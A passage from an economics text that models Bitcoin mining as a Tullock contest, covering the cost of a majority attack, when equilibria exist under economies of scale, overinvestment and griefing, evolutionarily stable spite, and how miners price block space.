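Budish's condition has miners spending the whole prize, but the three miners here spend only 65.3 of their 100. An attack from outside is no cheaper as a result, because anyone able to run computing power for less than 1.4 per unit would already be mining. An outsider would therefore pay at least 1.4 per unit, so matching the network's 71.4 units would cost at least 100 per period, the full prize. Budish makes the related point that when miners' costs are unequal, the zero-profit condition applies to the most expensive unit in use.

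An existing miner can attack more cheaply than an outsider. In a simple one-period version of Budish's model, a player that attacks with more than half of the computing power receives V instead of its share of the prize. Miner 1's rivals have 40.8 units in total, so miner 1 needs just over 40.8 units to attack. These would cost 32.7, and miner 1 would give up its honest profit of 18.4. Attacking is therefore more profitable than mining honestly if V is more than about 51, roughly half of what an outsider would need. Budish concedes that an attack from inside may be more realistic, since mining is concentrated.

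### Where the arguments conflict

Budish agrees with Ma and colleagues that under free entry miners spend roughly the whole reward, but they disagree about what would happen if the network cut that spending. Limiting entry to three identical miners would reduce spending from about 100 per period to 66.7, which Ma and colleagues would count as a saving if the ledger stayed sound. By Budish's condition, the network would also become cheaper to attack, unless something else stopped an attacker. Someone would also have to decide who may mine, and Bitcoin was designed to work without a trusted party of that kind.

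They differ mainly on what an attacker stands to lose. Ma and colleagues doubt that a monopoly miner would attack its own network, because double spending would be visible on the ledger and could destroy both confidence in it and the miner's future income. Budish's basic condition omits these losses and includes only the cost of running the machines during the attack.

That cost can overstate the deterrent. The attacker in the example pays 1,500 but earns a reward of 100 for each of the 15 blocks it mines, so it gets all its money back. Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero if the attacker is as efficient as honest miners, the difficulty does not rise and the currency keeps its value. He considers perfect efficiency unrealistic, but the result means that heavy spending on mining does not guarantee protection.

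The loss that Ma and colleagues have in mind may have protected Bitcoin so far. Mining machines are specialised and would lose much of their value if an attack made the currency collapse. By Budish's estimate, this could raise the cost of an attack by three to four orders of magnitude, enough to make the system's security cheap. But he objects that a system which is safe only because an attack would ruin it is vulnerable to attackers who might profit from the ruin. If the fear of collapse is the main deterrent, the network could spend less on mining without attracting ordinary thieves, but it would remain exposed to saboteurs.

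Competition among miners may also have benefits besides security. A single miner running the ledger on a laptop could charge users monopoly prices. Levy and colleagues credit Huberman, Leshno and Moallemi with the idea that Bitcoin's design protects users from monopoly prices even if it has no competitors as a payment system. In that earlier model, a monopolist serves only the users who value its service most, and serves them immediately. Bitcoin serves everyone but makes them wait, so the users' gain from avoiding monopoly prices has to be weighed against both the delay and the cost of mining.

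## When does the first-order condition give a true equilibrium?

All the equilibria so far come from a first-order condition, under which each miner invests until its marginal return equals its unit cost. At that point, investing slightly more or less barely changes the miner's profit. An equilibrium also requires that no other investment, including zero, would earn the miner more. With α = 1, the first-order condition guarantees an equilibrium. With α above 1, the condition can hold at investments where every miner loses money.

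### Why the condition is enough when α = 1

Fix the rivals' investments and suppose that at least one of them is positive. As miner i invests more, its profit changes at the rate

Y(1 − x_i)/S − c_i.

Differentiating once more gives

−2Y(1 − x_i)/S²,

which is negative for any share below 1. Profit is therefore strictly concave in the miner's own investment. A curve whose slope always falls can be flat at only one point, and that point is its peak. If the slope is zero or negative from the very first unit, the miner does best by staying out.

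In the three-miner equilibrium, miner 1's rivals have 40.8 units between them. The slope of miner 1's profit starts at 1.65, falls to zero at 30.6 units and is negative beyond that. If small changes from 30.6 units don't raise profit, large ones don't either, so we don't have to check separately whether 5 units or 300 would be more profitable.

### The jump at zero

This argument requires at least one rival to invest. If none does, a miner's reward jumps from zero to the whole prize as soon as it invests anything, and the first-order condition doesn't apply at that jump. When α = 1, this isn't a problem because the equation for c* always leaves at least two miners active. For more general contests, economists had to prove that an equilibrium exists despite the jump.

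In *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, Ewerhart and Quartieri (2019) prove that an equilibrium exists by first requiring every player to invest at least a small amount. This removes the jump in payoffs at zero investment, so standard theorems guarantee an equilibrium. They then let the minimum shrink towards zero and show that the players' investments cannot all shrink with it. For example, if two miners competing for a prize of 100 each invested only 0.01, extra investment would earn at a rate of 100 × 0.5/0.02, or 2,500, per unit against a unit cost of about 1, so both would want to invest more.

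The proof requires at least two players with money to spend. Ewerhart and Quartieri give an example in which only one of two players has a budget, and each has an equal chance of winning if neither invests. The player with the budget can win for certain by investing any positive amount. Because there is no smallest positive amount, that player has no best choice, and the game has no equilibrium of any kind.

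Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, argues that the jump comes from a careless choice of the lowest possible effort. He derives Tullock's formula from a tournament in which the player with the highest sum of effort and luck wins. In the version that matches the formula, the lowest possible effort is 1 instead of 0, so the denominator is never zero. In mining, the smallest machine on sale would set a similar minimum above zero.

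### Decreasing returns

Concavity also ensures that the first-order condition gives a true equilibrium in many contests besides the one with α = 1. Suppose player i's investment q_i produces an impact f_i(q_i), and the player's share of the prize equals the player's share of the total impact. *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games* (Szidarovszky and Okuguchi, 1997) proves that such a contest has exactly one pure equilibrium if every f_i is twice differentiable, strictly increasing and concave. Concavity means that an extra dollar never adds more impact than the dollar before it. The players can have different functions, and none of them expects to lose money in equilibrium.

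Tullock's function q^α is concave for α up to 1. When α is below 1, the function is infinitely steep at zero, which creates a technical problem. Ewerhart and Quartieri avoid it by letting players choose their impact directly and pay the investment it requires.

Cornes and Hartley (2001) use their share functions to give a shorter proof in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2005. If every f_i is concave, each player's share falls steadily as total impact rises, so the shares add up to 1 at only one total.

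Ewerhart and Quartieri go further by ruling out additional equilibria in which players randomise and by allowing for private information. Under their conditions, there is still a unique equilibrium even if miners do not know one another's costs, for instance if each player alone knows what the prize is worth to it and these values are independent.

There can be more than one equilibrium even with α = 1 if a player's costs depend on whether it wins. *Multiple Equilibria in Tullock Contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2011) gives an example in which two identical players pay 0.25 per unit of effort if they win and 1.75 if they lose. The game has three equilibria, and in two of them one player exerts much more effort than the other. This problem does not arise in mining because the electricity bill is the same whether or not a machine finds a block.

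### When α is above 1

Now let n identical players have a unit cost of 1 and any α. Differentiating a player's share with respect to its investment gives αx_i(1 − x_i)/q_i, so the first-order condition is

αY · x_i(1 − x_i)/q_i = 1, or q_i = αY · x_i(1 − x_i).

If all the players invest the same amount, each has a share of 1/n and invests

q = αY(n − 1)/n².

Each player receives Y/n, which leaves a profit of

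(Y/n) · [1 − α(n − 1)/n].

This is zero or more only if α ≤ n/(n − 1). Above that limit, every player would do better by investing nothing.

The usual check on a first-order condition does not catch the problem. A flat point is a local peak if the second derivative is negative there. For this contest, the second derivative of profit is

αY · x_i(1 − x_i)/q_i² · [α(1 − 2x_i) − 1].

Everything before the square bracket is positive, so the sign is that of α(1 − 2x_i) − 1. With x_i = 1/n, this is negative whenever α is below n/(n − 2). With two players it equals −1 for every α. The symmetric point therefore remains a local peak long after it has stopped being profitable:

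| Players | Profit is zero or more up to | Point is a local peak for α below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | α = 2 | no limit |
| 3 | α = 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | α = 1.33 | 2 |
| 10 | α = 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 100 | α = 1.010 | 1.020 |

Take three players with α = 2 and a prize of 1. The formula has each of them invest 2 × 2/9, or 4/9. The second derivative is negative, since 2 × (1 − 2/3) − 1 = −1/3. But each player receives 1/3 and pays 4/9, so each loses 1/9. If the other two invest 4/9 each, the remaining player faces these options:

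| Own investment | Share of the prize | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | −0.075 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −0.108 |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | −0.1145 |
| 0.444 | 33.3% | −0.1111 |
| 0.6 | 47.7% | −0.123 |
| 0.8 | 61.8% | −0.182 |

The investment of 0.444 satisfies the first-order condition but is only a local maximum. A player can't do better by investing slightly more or less, but would gain 1/9 by leaving the contest.

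The curve has this shape because a small investment achieves almost nothing when α is above 1. Investing 0.1 costs more than a fifth as much as investing 0.444 but has only a twentieth of the impact, so profit falls at first. Cornes and Hartley show that the profit curve then has at most two flat points and eventually becomes and stays negative. The best response is always either zero or the upper flat point, so the upper flat point is a best response if it earns at least zero. For identical players, an equilibrium in which everyone invests equally therefore exists exactly when α ≤ n/(n − 1).

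Overlooking the comparison with investing nothing led to a long dispute about Tullock's game. With two players, the formula has each invest αY/4, so at α = 3 they would together spend one and a half times the prize. Tullock returned to this "over dissipation" repeatedly in the 1980s because it suggested that rent seeking could waste more than the rent was worth. Baye and colleagues note that in 1984 he acknowledged that a failure of the second-order conditions might explain it. With two players, those conditions hold locally at any α. But at α = 3 each player would do better by investing nothing, and the excess spending is not part of any equilibrium.

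### Some players stay out

If all the players would lose money by investing equally, some may stay out. In the example with three players and α = 2, suppose that only two invest. Each invests 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, receives half the prize and breaks even. The third player cannot enter profitably, because an investment of q would earn q²/(q² + 1/2), which is less than q for every positive q. No player gains by changing their investment, so this is an equilibrium. Any of the three could be the one who stays out, so there are three such equilibria.

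Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A general analysis of rent-seeking games*, gave a complete account of the pure equilibria in this model. They stressed the shape of the reaction curve, which gives a player's best response to its rivals' investment. When α is above 1, the curve drops straight from a substantial investment to zero once rivals invest enough.

The number of active players is often indeterminate. Suppose three identical players compete for a prize of 1 with α = 1.5. If all three invest 1/3, they break even and have no reason to leave. But if only two are active, each invests 0.375 and makes a profit of 0.125, and the third would lose money at any positive investment. Both outcomes are equilibria, with total investment equal to the whole prize when three players are active and three quarters of it when two are. The first-order condition does not determine which one occurs.

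Cornes and Hartley work out the range for any number of identical players. With α = 1.1 and a large pool of players, their conditions allow anywhere from 5 to 11 active players. Another player could enter at a profit if only four were active, and all the active players would lose money if there were twelve. Five active players together spend 88 per cent of the prize, while eleven spend all of it. Ewerhart (2025), in *On asymmetric equilibria in rent-seeking contests with strictly increasing returns*, derives threshold values for each number of active players from two up to all but one.

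As with α = 1, one player can never be active alone under Tullock's rule. Gama and Rietzke (2017), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests*, change the rule slightly by adding a chance that nobody wins, which falls as players invest more. A lone player then has a reason to keep investing, and with strong enough increasing returns there is always an equilibrium in which one player invests and everyone else stays out.

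### Players who randomise

With α above 2, no pure equilibrium exists at all. The reason is a minimum size. An active player of any unit cost spends αY · x_i(1 − x_i) and receives Y · x_i, so it avoids a loss only if

x_i ≥ 1 − 1/α.

When α is above 2, this minimum is more than half the prize, so two players cannot both reach it. A single active player has no best investment either. For example, if two players with α = 3 each invest three quarters of the prize, both lose money and one leaves. The other then cuts its investment to almost nothing, and the first comes back.

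Any remaining equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players choose their investments at random with particular probabilities. Baye and colleagues found a way to calculate one by allowing only whole-number bids. In their simplest informative case, two players with α = 3 compete for a prize of 3. Each bids 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Against a rival that does this, all three bids have the same expected profit of 3/14 and a bid of 3 would lose money, so neither player can gain by changing its probabilities.

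On average each player bids 9/7, so together they spend 86 per cent of the prize. Baye and colleagues prove that average total spending cannot exceed the prize in equilibrium, because a player can always bid nothing and lose nothing. Spending can still exceed the prize in a single round. In about 18 per cent of rounds in the example, both players bid 2 and so spend 4 in total to compete for 3. As the bidding units get smaller, the players' expected profit approaches zero and their average total spending approaches the full prize.

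When players can invest any amount and choose it at random, they pick from an infinite list of separate amounts that get closer and closer to zero. The economist Christian Ewerhart showed this in 2015, as *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) recounts. An investment between two amounts on the list is too small to beat a rival who invests heavily and larger than necessary against one who invests little.

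Miners seem unlikely to behave like this. The mixed equilibrium assumes that they all choose once, at the same time, but mining hardware lasts for years and anyone can estimate total hashrate from public data. A miner that saw how much its rivals had happened to buy would usually want to change its own purchase.

### Unequal players

When players differ and α is above 1, the main difficulty is working out who is active. Let A be total impact, the sum of all the q_j^α. Cornes and Hartley show that each player has two thresholds. The player must be active if total impact is below the lower threshold and inactive if it is above the upper one. Between the two, either is possible. For a player with α = 1.5, a unit cost of 1 and a prize of 1, the thresholds are 0.385 and 0.577. In the equilibrium where two such players are active and a third is inactive, total impact is 0.459, which lies between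 the thresholds, so identical players can end up in different positions.

A set of active players forms an equilibrium if their preferred shares add up to 1 at a total impact low enough that they all stay in and high enough that no one else enters. Sometimes no set qualifies. Suppose two miners have unit costs of 1 and 2, with α = 1.5 and a prize of 100. The first-order conditions give the high-cost miner a share of 26 per cent, which is below the minimum of one third, so it would spend 29 to receive 26. If it leaves, the other miner cuts its spending to almost nothing, which makes it profitable for the high-cost miner to return. With α = 1, the less efficient of two miners keeps a profitable share however large the cost difference, but with α = 1.5, there is no pure equilibrium once one miner's unit cost exceeds about 1.6 times the other's.

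In *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) study how hard it is for a computer to find an equilibrium when players can have different exponents. Players with exponents up to 1 are easy to handle because total impact alone determines whether they take part. At most one player with an exponent above 2 can be active, since it would need more than half the prize. Players with exponents between 1 and 2 make the problem hard because each might be active or inactive. With twenty such players, there are about a million possible sets of active players, and with a hundred there are about 10^30.

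If there are only a few such players, a computer can check every set quickly. He and colleagues prove that when the number of such players can grow, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method for solving the problem is always fast. Their proof uses the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, much as the active players' shares must add up to 1.

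They also give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its investment. The bound on its running time grows with 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples the bound. The hardness result concerns the worst case. If a hundred players all had an exponent of 1.1, at most eleven could be active, which cuts the number of possible sets of active players from 10^30 to about 10^14.

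### Economies of scale in mining

In Bitcoin, α can exceed 1 when investment is measured in money, because large miners get cheaper power and cooling. Arnosti and Weinberg add that large miners may also collect slightly more than their share of rewards. When two miners find a block at about the same time, the network keeps only one, and a large miner is more likely to find the next block and so ensure that its own is kept.

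An α just above 1 means modest savings. With α = 1.1, a second batch of computing power costs 88 per cent as much as the first, and with α = 100/99, it costs 98.6 per cent as much.

Even so, these savings limit the number of miners. Since each active miner needs a share of at least 1 − 1/α, there can be at most

α/(α − 1)

of them. Arnosti and Weinberg give the limit as 21 miners for α = 1.05 and 11 for α = 1.1. It holds however many people would like to mine, and whether or not their costs are equal. It is also the earlier condition rearranged, because n ≤ α/(α − 1) and α ≤ n/(n − 1) are the same inequality. Cornes and Hartley had already stated this limit in 2001 for contests in general, so what Arnosti and Weinberg contributed was its application to mining and a version that takes account of cost differences. If miners i and j are both active, they show that

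x_i ≥ 1 − c_i/(α · c_j).

With α = 1.1, an active miner whose unit cost is 20 per cent below an active rival's has at least 27 per cent of the market, compared with 20 per cent when α = 1.

Economies of scale can also keep the lowest-cost miners out, whereas with α = 1 the active miners are always those with the lowest costs. Arnosti and Weinberg construct equilibria in which the lowest-cost miner stays out because the incumbents are already large and it could not recover the cost of matching them. Who mines may therefore depend on who started first. In their example with α = 1.1, eleven incumbents can keep out a miner whose unit cost is 8 per cent lower than theirs. With α = 2, two incumbents can keep out one whose cost is 29 per cent lower.

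The limit of 11 or 21 miners assumes that the savings continue at every size. With α = 1.1, each doubling of a miner's computing power cuts its cost per hash by about 6 per cent, no matter how large it already is, so a miner a thousand times the size of another would pay 47 per cent less per hash. If the savings ran out once a miner was big enough to get the best electricity tariff, miners above that size would compete roughly as they would if α were 1. A larger prize could then support more of them, as it does when the only economy of scale is a fixed cost of entry.

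## What does a miner lose by investing more than the equilibrium amount?

With α = 1, a miner that invests more than its equilibrium amount earns less, as long as its rivals don't react. The loss from a small increase is tiny because the miner's larger share of the prize almost covers the cost of the extra computing power. Rivals lose far more, since they receive less of the prize and still pay the same costs. A miner therefore has a reason to overinvest if it wants to out-earn its rivals, but not if it cares only about its own profit.

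### The exact loss

In equilibrium, total investment is Y/c*. Keep every rival's investment fixed and let miner i add z times that total, so that z = 0.1 means adding a tenth of the network's computing power. Its share rises from x_i to (x_i + z)/(1 + z), which increases its reward by

Y(1 − x_i) · z/(1 + z).

The new units cost c_i · z · Y/c*. For an active miner, c_i/c* equals 1 − x_i, so the extra cost is

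Y(1 − x_i) · z.

The difference between the two is the miner's loss:

Y(1 − x_i) · z²/(1 + z).

Levy and colleagues prove this as a lemma and later use it to show when overinvesting to gain power over prices is unprofitable for a miner. They state the loss as a lower bound because the lemma also covers miners that invest nothing in equilibrium, but the bound is exact for active miners.

Miner 1 in the three-miner example has 42.9 per cent of a network of 71.4 units. With z = 0.1, it adds 7.14 units at 0.8 each, which costs 5.71. Its share rises to 48.1 per cent and its revenue by 5.19, so it loses 0.52. This 23 per cent expansion reduces its profit of 18.4 by less than 3 per cent.

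The formula also works for cuts in investment, with z negative. Removing 7.14 units would lower miner 1's profit by 0.63. A miner that removes all its units has z = −x_i and loses Y · x_i², its whole equilibrium profit.

### Why small increases are almost free

In equilibrium, miner 1's next unit would earn almost exactly its cost of 0.8. Each further unit earns less, and after 7.14 extra units, one more would earn only 0.66, which is 0.14 less than it costs. The shortfall averages about 0.07 per extra unit, which adds up to the loss of 0.52 over the 7.14 units.

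Doubling the increase doubles the number of extra units and nearly doubles the average shortfall per unit, so the loss almost quadruples, to 1.90. For small z, the loss is roughly proportional to z². For very large z, it grows more nearly in proportion to z, because miner 1 can gain at most the 57.1 that its rivals were receiving, while each extra unit still costs 0.8.

A miner that stays out in equilibrium has no such leeway. If its unit cost is 1.5 and the network pays 1.4 per unit, it loses 0.1 on the first unit. If it added 1 per cent of the network's computing power, it would lose 0.08, about eight times what the formula for active miners gives.

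### The cost of a larger share

A miner that wants influence over prices or over the ledger needs a larger share, so it helps to restate the loss in those terms. To raise its share by w, miner i must choose z = w/(1 − x_i − w). Substituting this into the formula gives a loss of

Y · w²/(1 − x_i − w).

For miner 1, the figures are:

| Gain in share (percentage points) | New share | Units added | Loss | Levy and colleagues' simpler bound |
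|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9% | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 47.9% | 6.8 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 52.9% | 15.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 62.9% | 38.5 | 10.8 | 2 |
| 30 | 72.9% | 78.9 | 33.2 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 500 | 350 | 12.5 |

The last column is Y · w²/2, a lower bound on the loss that Levy and colleagues derive as a corollary of their lemma. It is convenient because it does not depend on the miner's share or cost, and it also holds for inactive miners. But it is loose. Since 1 − x_i − w is never more than 1, the true loss is always at least Y · w², twice the bound. For miner 1, the loss is at least 3.5 times the bound, and it is 28 times the bound in the last row. The factor of one half comes from their proof, which replaces z²/(1 + z) with the smaller z²/2 for z up to 1.

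Miner 1 can reach half of the network's computing power quite cheaply. If it mines honestly, adding the 10.2 units it needs reduces its profit by 1.02 per period, or about 6 per cent.

A large miner loses more than a small one when each gains the same number of percentage points. To gain 5 points, miner 1 loses 0.48 and miner 2 loses 0.38. Miner 1 pays less per unit but needs 6.8 units, while miner 2 needs 5.4.

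### What the rivals lose

The prize is fixed, so the rivals' combined reward falls by exactly the extra reward miner i gains, Y(1 − x_i) · z/(1 + z). Their costs stay the same, so their profit falls by the same amount. When miner 1 adds 7.14 units, miners 2 and 3 lose 2.6 each, or 5.19 together, which is ten times the profit miner 1 gives up.

In general, the rivals lose 1/z for every unit that the expanding miner loses. The new machines cost 5.71 and add nothing to the prize, so the three miners' combined profit falls by 5.71. Miner 1 bears one eleventh of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

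Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed measuring this kind of behaviour with a "griefing factor". George (2023) explains in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* that "griefing" is video-game slang for spoiling other people's play for no gain, or even at a loss. The griefing factor is the harm to others divided by the griefer's own loss. If Alice can give up 1 dollar to deprive Bob of 2, her griefing factor is 2.

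Cheung, Leonardos and colleagues (2021), in *From Griefing to Stability in Blockchain Mining Economies*, applied the measure to mining and found the factor of 1/z. For miner 1, it works out as follows:

| Units added | z | Miner 1's loss | Rivals' combined loss | Griefing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.57 | 100 |
| 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 5.19 | 10 |
| 28.6 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 2.5 |
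| 53.6 | 0.75 | 18.4 | 24.5 | 1.33 |
| 71.4 | 1 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 1 |

The griefing factor has no upper limit, but, as Cheung and colleagues point out, the harm approaches zero as the factor grows without limit. In the first row, the factor is 100, but the rivals lose only 0.57 out of a combined profit of 16.3. The third row is more serious because Miner 1 wipes out its rivals' profit and still earns 11.8.

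Miner 1 breaks even in the fourth row. An expanding miner's profit reaches zero when the reward per unit has fallen to its own unit cost, which happens when total investment is Y/c_i. Since the total started at Y/c*, the break-even increase is

Y/c_i − Y/c*.

For miner 1 this is 125 − 71.4 = 53.6 units. At that point its rivals have lost Y · x_i(1 − x_i), the same amount miner 1 spent in equilibrium. Their combined profit of 16.3 has become a loss of 8.2. A miner with lower costs than everyone else can therefore push all its rivals into loss without losing money itself.

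Overinvesting could be profitable if it made a rival leave for good. Suppose miner 1 adds 28.6 units for one period, at a cost of 6.5, and miner 3 stops mining. With only two miners left, miner 1's equilibrium profit would be 30.9 per period instead of 18.4, so it would soon recover the cost. But once miner 1 cut back, each unit would earn 1.8, well above miner 3's cost of 1. Miner 3 would want to return, and could do so quickly if it had kept its machines.

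### Earning more than the others

In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, newcomers with a different strategy cannot do better than the rest. *Is it really Overdissipation?* (Leininger, 2019) describes Mark Schaffer's 1988 version for small populations, where a single deviator can affect everyone else. Schaffer's definition requires that no deviator end up with more profit than the players who did not deviate, whereas Nash equilibrium considers only a player's own profit.

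The difference matters in a contest. Suppose three identical miners with a unit cost of 1 compete for a prize of 100. In the Nash equilibrium each invests 22.2. The table compares this with investments of 33.3:

| Two miners each invest | The third invests | The third's profit | Profit of each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 22.2 | 33.3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
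| 33.3 | 22.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 33.3 | 44.4 | −4.4 | −3.3 |

A miner that raises its investment from 22.2 to 33.3 earns less than before but more than its rivals, so the Nash equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. If all three miners invest 33.3, none makes a profit. A miner that then cuts back to 22.2 earns 2.8, but its rivals gain even more, and a miner that expands further loses more than its rivals do. Investing 33.3 is therefore evolutionarily stable.

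The general formula follows from treating each miner as if it maximised its own profit minus the average profit of its n − 1 rivals. Every unit of reward it wins also lowers that average by 1/(n − 1), so it behaves as if the prize were nY/(n − 1). Putting this larger prize into the Nash formula, Y(n − 1)/(n²c), gives an investment of

Y/(nc)

for each miner. Each spends Y/n, and together they spend the whole prize. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, first analysed Tullock's game in this way and described the behaviour as spite. The gap between the two solutions shrinks as the number of miners grows, because total spending in Nash equilibrium also approaches the whole prize.

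When α is above 1, the evolutionarily stable spending is αY/n for each of n miners, so their total spending, αY, exceeds the prize, Y. With α = 1.1 and a prize of 100, ten miners would spend 110 in total and each would lose 1. The usual explanation for this spending is that players copy whoever is doing best. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects to this explanation because players who could avoid a loss by staying out would not keep copying a strategy that loses money.

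Leininger answers that contests in nature have more at stake than the prize, because whatever the winner gets comes from the losers. If the n − 1 losers each lose an equal share of the prize Y, the difference between winning and losing is nY/(n − 1), and stable spending never exceeds that. This reasoning fits mining less well than it fits animals fighting over food they all need, because a miner that switches off its machines doesn't have to pay for another miner's reward.

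### Rivals with different costs

Schaffer's definition assumes identical players. Cheung and colleagues use griefing factors to extend it to miners with different costs. Under their definition, an outcome is stable if no miner can harm a rival by more than it harms itself. This test applies only to deviations that leave the deviator worse off. In the example, a miner that cuts its investment from 33.3 to 22.2 gains, so it is not griefing.

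With unequal costs, their solution keeps the Nash shares and multiplies every investment by n/(n − 1). The original three miners would then run a total of 107.1 units instead of 71.4. Miner 1's profit would fall from 18.4 to 6.1 per period, and miners 2 and 3 would each lose 2.0.

With three or more unequal miners, this outcome is stable only if each miner compares itself with the average of its rivals. If miner 2 added one more unit, it would lose about 0.33, which is about the same as its rivals' average loss. But miner 1 would lose 0.40 and miner 3 would lose 0.27, so miner 2 could still improve its position relative to miner 1.

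### Do miners care about relative profit?

Relative profit is a sensible objective when survival depends on rank. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) mention "rank and yank" schemes at companies such as General Electric, which dismiss or reassign the lowest-rated employees. They created a similar situation in an experiment in which four people repeatedly competed for a prize of 100, divided in proportion to their investments. After each round there was a 10 per cent chance that a newcomer would replace one of them. In one version the lowest earner of that round was replaced, and in the other the choice was random.

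The Nash investment in this game is 18.75 and the evolutionarily stable one is 25. A player who invests 25 never earns less than the average of the other three, whatever the others invest. If the others invest 35 on average, the player loses 5.8 and the others lose 8.1 on average. If the others invest 15 on average, the player earns 10.7 and the others earn 6.4 on average. A player who invests 25 can be removed only if all four earn the same and that player loses the tie-break.

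Average investment was close to 25 when the lowest earner had to leave, and higher and more erratic when removal was random. Duffy and colleagues had expected random removal to lower investment, because it gives people no reason to care about rank. The experiment supports the evolutionary prediction where rank decides who survives, but it provides no evidence that people otherwise settle at the Nash level.

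Bitcoin has no rule that removes the lowest earner. A miner leaves when it can no longer cover its costs, and losing less than a competitor does not help it cover them. At the evolutionarily stable point, high-cost miners would lose money every period, so they would do better to leave. Relative profit is a more plausible objective for managers whose pay depends on beating competitors, or for a miner that hopes to drive a rival out permanently. George adds people with outside interests who might profit from damage to a network, and "trolls" who will pay a little to annoy others.

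George also models how willing each miner is to grief. Suppose miner 1 will give up 1 unit of profit whenever this costs its rivals at least 10. It then behaves as if the prize were 10 per cent larger. If its rivals know this and adjust, miner 1 raises its investment from 30.6 units to 34.2, and each rival cuts its own from 20.4 to 19.6. Miner 1's profit rises from 18.4 to 19.3 because its rivals invest less, whereas the loss formula assumes that their investments stay fixed. If all three miners were this spiteful, each would invest 10 per cent more, their shares would not change, and all of them would earn less.

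## How do miners price block space once their shares are fixed?

A miner can sell all of its block space or withhold some to raise the price. Every miner receives the higher price, but only the one withholding space loses sales, so withholding is profitable only for a miner with a large enough share. If processing a transaction costs nothing, a small price increase is profitable only when the miner's share exceeds the price elasticity of demand. This limit protects users who don't mind whose block their transaction goes into, but not users who need the very next block, because only one miner can sell it to them.

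### One price for all users

In the pricing stage of the model by Levy and colleagues, the total block space Q is fixed and miner i can sell Q_i = Q · x_i of it. The demand curve D(p) gives the amount of space wanted by users who value a transaction at p or more. Each miner runs a first-price auction with a reserve, in which the highest bidders win and pay what they bid, and the miner rejects bids below its reserve. Each user wants only one transaction recorded and can bid in any auction.

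Although winners pay their own bids, in equilibrium they all pay the same price. If one user paid 5 dollars and another paid 3, the first could have saved money by bidding in the second user's auction, because no single user is large enough to move the price by switching.

Suppose that demand is D(p) = 1 − p, that total block space is Q = 3/4 and that three miners have 1/4 each. If no reserve is above 0.25, the price is the market-clearing price p₀ = 0.25, at which users want exactly 0.75 units. If one miner sets a reserve of 0.3, users want only 0.7 units at that price. The other two miners sell all of their 0.5 units, also at 0.3 because users compete for the space, and the miner who set the reserve sells the remaining 0.2. With a reserve of 0.6, that miner would sell nothing, since the other two could serve everyone willing to pay more than 0.5.

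### Why only one miner withholds

In equilibrium, either all the block space sells at p₀ or exactly one miner, the price-setter, leaves some of its space unsold. Two miners cannot share this role. Suppose miners 2 and 3 both set a reserve of 0.4. Users want 0.6 units, miner 1 sells 0.25, and the other two split the remaining 0.35. Each sells 0.175 and earns 0.07. If miner 2 lowered its reserve to 0.39, it would sell all of its 0.25 units. The price would stay at 0.4 because of miner 3's reserve, so miner 2's revenue would rise to 0.10.

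A miner also would not keep a reserve price so high that it sells nothing. It could earn something by lowering the reserve to just below the going price, as long as that price exceeds its processing cost.

### The withholding test

Let k be the cost of processing one transaction, and suppose that the other miners sell all their space. At the market-clearing price, miner i earns (p₀ − k) · Q_i. If it raises the price to p, total sales fall by Q − D(p), and the whole fall comes out of miner i's own sales. It does not gain if

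(p − k) · [Q_i − (Q − D(p))] ≤ (p₀ − k) · Q_i,

which rearranges to

(p − p₀) · Q_i ≤ (p − k) · (Q − D(p)).

The left side is what the higher price would add if miner i still sold all its space. The right side is what it loses on the space it leaves unsold. Dividing by p − p₀ gives the test that Levy and colleagues prove:

Q · x_i ≤ (p − k)(Q − D(p))/(p − p₀) for every p above p₀.

With the same k for every miner, the right side is also the same, so all miners pass the test if the largest one does. Neither spending on computing power nor the block reward appears in the test, because miners have already paid for the computing power and collect the reward whether or not their blocks are full.

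For very small price rises, (Q − D(p))/(p − p₀) approaches −D′(p₀), the rate at which users drop out as the price rises. With k = 0, the test becomes

x_i ≤ −p₀ · D′(p₀)/Q.

The right side is the price elasticity of demand at p₀, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose it is 0.2. A miner that raises the price by 1 per cent then reduces the whole network's sales by 0.2 per cent. If the miner has a 10 per cent share, it loses 2 per cent of its own sales and earns less. If it has a 40 per cent share, it loses only 0.5 per cent of its sales and earns more.

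A miner that would lose from a small price rise may still gain from a large one. Suppose there is space for 100 transactions, and 60 users value a transaction at 10 while 40 value it at 1. The market-clearing price is 1, at which a miner with half the space earns 50. If the miner raises its price to 1.5, the 40 low-value users leave, and it makes only 10 sales and earns 15. At a price of 10, it would still make those 10 sales and would earn 100.

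Levy and colleagues rule out such cases in their main results by assuming that demand is "regular". This means that p + D(p)/D′(p) never falls as p rises, so each additional sale adds no more to total revenue than the one before. A miner's profit is then concave in the amount it sells, so if a small price rise does not increase profit, a larger one does not either.

If a miner fails the test, it can act as price-setter and choose the p that maximises

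(p − k) · [D(p) − Q(1 − x_i)].

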